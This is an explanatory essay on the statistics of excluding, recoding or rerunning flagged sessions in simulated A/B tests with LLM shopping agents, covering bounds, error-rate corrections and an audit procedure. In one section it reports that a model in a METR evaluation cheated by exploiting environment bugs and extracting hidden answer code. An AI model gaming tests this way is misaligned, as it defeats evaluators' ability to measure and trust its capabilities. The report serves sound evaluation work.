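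Dropping participants who fail a check can bias a comparison between conditions even when the failure rates are equal. The proof uses three equally common types of participant. The first type always has an outcome of 1 and fails the check only in condition A. The second always has an outcome of 0 and fails only in condition B. The third also always has an outcome of 0 but never fails. The conditions have no effect on anyone's outcome, and a third of participants fail in each. Yet dropping the participants who fail leaves an average outcome of 0 in condition A and 1/2 in condition B.

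Aronow and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated a survey experiment on support for using nuclear weapons, with 2,733 participants. In two of the conditions, 6.4% and 7.5% of participants failed the check, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one and 63.7% in the other. Dropping them also changed the findings. Among the remaining participants, support for a nuclear strike seemed to rise steadily as the conventional alternative became less effective, but in the full sample it was practically the same whether that alternative had a moderate or a large disadvantage.

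#### The same problem in a store

Suppose an experimenter sends the same 300 personas to both themes. Without faults, 60 would buy under either theme. But 30 of the non-buyers get stuck in the old theme, and 30 of the buyers get stuck in the new one. The fault rate is 10% in both arms, but excluding the faulty sessions leaves 60 purchases in 270 sessions under the old theme (22%) and 30 in 270 under the new one (11%).

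In a simulation, a researcher can run the same persona and intent on both themes, whereas a human participant can't come to both conditions fresh. The analyst can therefore partly remedy the problem by excluding both of a persona's sessions whenever either is faulty. In the example, this leaves 240 pairs with 30 purchases under each theme, so the false difference disappears.

This keeps the mix of personas equal across the arms, but it does not remove all bias, because a persona's sessions vary from run to run. If an agent is more likely to get stuck in runs where it was about to buy, exclusion still removes too many purchases from the theme where this happens.

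#### Checking for unequal exclusion

Companies that test on real visitors watch for a related warning sign, sample ratio mismatch, in which the counted users are not split between the arms as planned. Spotify's *Sample ratio mismatch* lists bot filtering as one cause. A filter that relies on page structure may remove more users from one arm when the treatment changes that structure. Microsoft requires every A/B test to pass a mismatch check before anyone analyzes the effects.

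An audit can compare flag rates directly because the analyst knows how many sessions each arm had before exclusion. This is a more sensitive check than comparing the number of sessions left in each arm. If the evaluator flags 30 of 600 control sessions and 90 of 600 treatment sessions, the remaining 570 and 510 are still compatible with an even split (*p* ≈ 0.07), but the flag rates of 5% and 15% leave almost no doubt that the underlying rates differ. Such a difference proves that the theme affects the flags, but equal rates don't rule out an effect, as the 300 personas show.

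#### Faults that people would share

Excluding flagged sessions can remove part of the effect the test is supposed to measure, since a menu that confuses agents may confuse people too.

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats trouble in a session as evidence about the website. Agents carried out tasks on ten websites of British banks and fashion retailers, and a language model turned the logs of 145 sessions into suggestions for improving the sites. Longer sessions, in which the agents also expressed more negative emotions, tended to produce more useful suggestions. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.36, depending on which parts of the log the model received.

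This is weak evidence that agents and people get stuck in the same places, because longer logs also contain more material to comment on. Another language model judged most of the suggestions, and Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure whether the changes would help real users. Still, the evidence is a good reason to check where a loop occurred before discarding the session.

### How far off could the result be?

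An analyst can calculate the range of effects compatible with the data instead of assuming that excluded sessions resemble the rest. The effects are those on agents whose sessions would be sound under either theme, because only these agents can be compared fairly.

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed such bounds for an experiment on Job Corps, an American job-training program. Researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and the program affected who had one. Lee calculates the excess share of employed people in one group and removes that share from the top of the group's wage distribution, then from the bottom instead. The two results bound the program's effect on wages. The method assumes that the program moves people into work or out of it, but not both.

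For a store, the matching assumption is that the new theme can trap an agent that the old one would not, but never the reverse. Take 1,000 sessions per arm, with 950 sound ones in control and 850 in treatment, and a 10% add-to-cart rate among the sound sessions in each. About 100 of the sound control sessions then belong to agents that the new theme would have trapped, but nobody knows which 100:

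- If they include all 95 purchases, the comparable control rate is 0%, and the new theme raises the rate by 10 points.
- If they include no purchases, the comparable control rate is 95/850 = 11.2%, and the new theme lowers the rate by 1.2 points.

Simply excluding the flagged sessions gives an estimated effect of exactly zero, but the data are compatible with anything from −1.2 to +10 points. Aronow and colleagues' bounds, which allow for each theme to trap agents that the other would not, run from −7.5 to +10.6 points here. In their own replication, the bounds for all the conditions overlapped.

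The bounds are narrower when the arms have similar fault rates. If 5% of control sessions and 6% of treatment sessions were faulty, the one-direction assumption would give a range of only −0.1 to +1.0 points. Similarly, Lee estimated an effect on wages of 4.2% to 4.3% at week 90, even though wages were missing for about 54% of people. All these calculations assume the flags are correct, so evaluator errors add further uncertainty.

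### Keeping, excluding, recoding or rerunning

The table shows the measured effect of the new theme, in percentage points, under each way of handling flags. Sound sessions convert at 10% in both arms, and faults occur in 5% of control sessions and 15% of treatment sessions. Faulty sessions convert at 50% in the columns for mistaken purchases and at 0% in the columns for blocked purchases. The evaluator never flags a sound session.

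| Flagged sessions | Mistaken purchases, all flagged | Mistaken purchases, half flagged | Blocked purchases, all flagged | Blocked purchases, half flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +4.0 | +4.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Exclude | 0.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Count as no purchase | −1.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Rerun until unflagged | 0.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Keeping every session corresponds to an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares all participants according to the group they were assigned to. Aronow and colleagues recommend this approach because random assignment guarantees an unbiased estimate. In a simulated test, however, the guarantee applies to the theme's effect on the agents, with whatever faults they have. People who fail a manipulation check still give human responses, but an agent that repeatedly clicks an element missing from the page may be doing something no shopper would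 do, so an unbiased estimate for agents can still mislead a merchant.

In the table, excluding flagged sessions gives the right answer when the evaluator finds every fault, but only because the example assumes that faults occur at random. It also assumes that none of the faults would have affected people.

Counting flagged sessions as no purchase prevents a mistaken purchase from helping a theme and keeps every agent in the comparison. But it penalizes whichever theme has more faults, including faults that affect only agents. False flags also do more harm than they would if flagged sessions were excluded, because each one can turn a genuine purchase into a failure.

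An experimenter can rerun a flagged session with the same persona and intent until a run passes, which is rarely possible in experiments on people. If every persona eventually produces an unflagged session, both arms keep their full set of personas, and this avoids the imbalance that simple exclusion can create. But rerunning selects the runs in which the agent happened to avoid the trouble, so a theme whose checkout button fails half the time would look as good as one whose button always works.

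#### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation by METR (2026) shows how much the treatment of flagged sessions can affect a result. METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

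| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts produced a very wide interval because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Excluding flagged sessions would harm a simulated A/B test in a similar way if most of them came from one important group of shoppers, such as those ready to buy.

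METR was estimating one model's ability, however, and some of this distortion could cancel out in a comparison of two arms.

### Correcting the number of flags

An analyst often wants to know how many sessions are really faulty, both to judge the simulation and to compare the arms. The share of flagged sessions, *p*, does not answer this because it includes false alarms and omits missed faults. With recall *R* and specificity *S*,

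*p* = *Rf* + (1 − *S*)(1 − *f*).

Solving for *f* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

*f* = (*p* + *S* − 1) / (*R* + *S* − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model evaluators. If an evaluator flags 7.75% of sessions and has a recall of 60% and a specificity of 95%, the estimated fault share is

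(0.0775 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0275 / 0.55 = 5%.

This means 100 of 2,000 sessions are faulty. The evaluator flags 60 of them and misses the other 40. It also flags 95 sound sessions, so its precision is 60/155, or about 39%.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity. The same flags would imply a fault share of 6.7% if the true specificity were 96%, but only 1.4% if it were 93%. Distinguishing 93% from 96% takes several hundred sessions labeled as sound.

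#### When the evaluator flags almost nothing

At a specificity of 95%, false alarms alone should produce a flag rate of about 5%. If the evaluator flags nothing, the correction formula gives an estimate of −9%, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such negative estimates with zero when it applies the correction to a model that judges whether two reviewer comments are similar. This keeps the estimate within the possible range, but a zero obtained this way is not evidence that faults are absent.

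Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that no correction can recover defects from a gate that flags nothing. The release gate for their food-ordering agent passed every round in a batch with 23 confirmed defects. They also calculate that a flag rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56% if recall were between 18% and 22% and specificity between 95% and 100%. They present this only as an illustration, since they had not measured specificity and had calculated recall over patterns of defects instead of individual conversations.

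#### Confidence intervals

The estimated fault share is uncertain because the analyst has only a limited number of sessions, and because recall and specificity are themselves estimates from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine these sources of error. For *n* audited sessions, *m* labeled faulty ones and *k* labeled sound ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

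[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *f*)²*S*(1 − *S*)/*k* + *f*²*R*(1 − *R*)/*m* ] / (*R* + *S* − 1)².

As an evaluator's recall and specificity approach the level of guessing, the denominator *R* + *S* − 1 approaches zero and the interval grows without limit. In simulations with 1,000 test cases and 200 labeled ones, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw judgments almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

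In the example with 2,000 sessions, labeling 100 faulty and 100 sound sessions gives an estimate of 5% with a margin of ±7.7 points, which is too wide to be useful. About 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot sample and then dividing the remaining labels to suit the evaluator's error rates. When faults are rare, this means labeling mostly sound sessions.

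Sometimes it is better to estimate the fault rate from human labels alone than to correct the evaluator's estimate. If the evaluator's recall and specificity are equal, the corrected estimate has lower variance only when the true rate is close enough to one-half. With both at 95%, the true rate must be between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, met the condition for lower variance, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Human labels alone will usually be better for auditing a reliable agent, because its faults are rare.

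#### Prediction-powered inference

The analyst does not have to choose between the evaluator and the human labels. Prediction-powered inference starts with the labels and uses the evaluator's flags to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. A refined version called PPI++ estimates the fault share as

*f* = *h* + *λ*(*p* − *q*),

where *h* is the share of faulty sessions in a random labeled sample, *q* is the share of that sample the evaluator flagged, and *p* is the share it flagged among all sessions. The weight *λ* depends on how informative the flags are, and if they are worthless, it falls to zero and leaves the human estimate.

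Suppose people label 200 sessions and find 8 faulty ones (4%). The evaluator flagged 13 of those 200 (6.5%), compared with 7.75% of all sessions, so the sample apparently contained slightly too few suspicious sessions. For the evaluator in the example, the best *λ* is about one-third, which raises the estimated fault rate from 4% to 4.4%.

Labeling separate random samples of flagged and unflagged sessions works at least as well. If a share *v* of the flagged sessions and a share *w* of the unflagged ones turn out to be faulty, the fault share is

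*f* = *pv* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

These are the 95% margins that 200 labels would give in the example, where 5% of 2,000 sessions are faulty:

| Use of the 200 labels | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 faulty and 100 sound sessions | ±7.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | ±6.4 |
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±3.0 |
| PPI++, random sample | ±2.7 |
| 50 flagged and 150 unflagged sessions, weighted | ±2.4 |

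The margins are approximate, especially where a sample contains only a few faults, but the Rogan-Gladen correction is clearly a poor use of labels from the simulation under study. Its advantage is that it can reuse labels collected earlier. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when faults are more common in the labeled data than in the new data, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. The correction stays unbiased only if the evaluator's recall and specificity are the same in both.

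### When error rates differ between arms

Recall and specificity may also differ between two themes. Suppose 5% of sessions are faulty in both arms and recall is 60% in both. The new theme loads more products each time an agent scrolls, and the evaluator sometimes mistakes the scrolling for a loop, so its specificity is 95% in control but 90% in treatment. It then flags 12.5% of treatment sessions. Correcting both arms with a specificity of 95% gives a fault share of 5% in control and 13.6% in treatment, although the true shares are equal.

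Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can fail with real data. Two judges marked the answers of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to benchmark questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. These are the estimates from the answers marked by Mistral Large:

| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
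|---|---|---|
| Raw judgments | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and made the wrong model look like the clear winner. Only PPI++ got the direction right, and its interval still missed the true value. The judge was close to useless for Gemma's answers, where *R* + *S* − 1 was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

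Fiedler recommends reporting judge quality for each model, along with the difference between the models and its confidence interval. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but a shared correction can still be misleading when there is no clear difference. On math questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in judge quality included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

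An audit can address this by labeling sessions from both arms. The labels improve estimates of the share of faulty sessions by correcting for the evaluator's mistakes, but excluding flagged sessions can still bias the result because the sound sessions in the two arms may come from different kinds of agents.

### A validation procedure

The following procedure combines these precautions. No published study has tested it as a whole.

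1. **Screen personas before assignment.** Aronow and colleagues' objection does not apply to checks that come before the treatment. The experimenter can run each persona on an unrelated store and drop those whose agents cannot follow their instructions. This won't catch faults that only one of the themes causes.

2. **Fix the rules in advance.** The team should write down the fault definitions, the evaluator's model and prompt, and the main way of handling flags before anyone compares the arms. Otherwise it can pick whichever treatment of flags gives the result it hoped for.

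3. **Blind the evaluator to the arm.** A program should remove theme names, version numbers and any mention of "control" or "treatment" from the logs, then mix the two arms in random order. The evaluator may still recognize a layout, and its errors may still depend on the page, so blinding does not replace labels from each arm.

4. **Label random samples from each arm.** People should read both flagged and unflagged sessions without seeing the flags. In the example above, 50 flagged and 150 unflagged sessions per arm gave the smallest margin. At five minutes a log, 400 sessions take about 33 hours.

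5. **Let the readers disagree first.** Two or more people should label the sessions independently and then discuss their differences. When Chowdhury and colleagues' three experts did this with 43 suggestions, their kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.72. The first figure is worth reporting too, because it shows how clear the definitions are.

6. **Record whether a person could have met the same obstacle.** A broken button is part of the theme's effect, whereas a click on an element that never existed is probably not. The analyst can then report what happens if only the faults peculiar to agents are excluded.

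7. **Estimate the evaluator's errors separately for each arm.** The results should include recall, precision, specificity and the corrected fault share, all with confidence intervals. When calculating these by resampling, the analyst should draw whole personas with their sessions from both arms, because sessions that share a persona are not independent.

8. **Report the result under every treatment of flags.** The table should show the difference in add-to-cart rate with flagged sessions kept, excluded singly, excluded in pairs, counted as no purchase and rerun, together with the bounds for exclusion.

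If the new theme wins under every treatment of the flagged sessions, the choice of treatment probably did not decide the test, although missed faults still could have. If the winner changes, the test has no clear result until someone has read the sessions that changed it, starting with the flagged ones that ended in a purchase. A study that compares simulated shifts with human ones should also recalculate its alignment rate and correlation under each treatment. Neither SimGym paper reports this.
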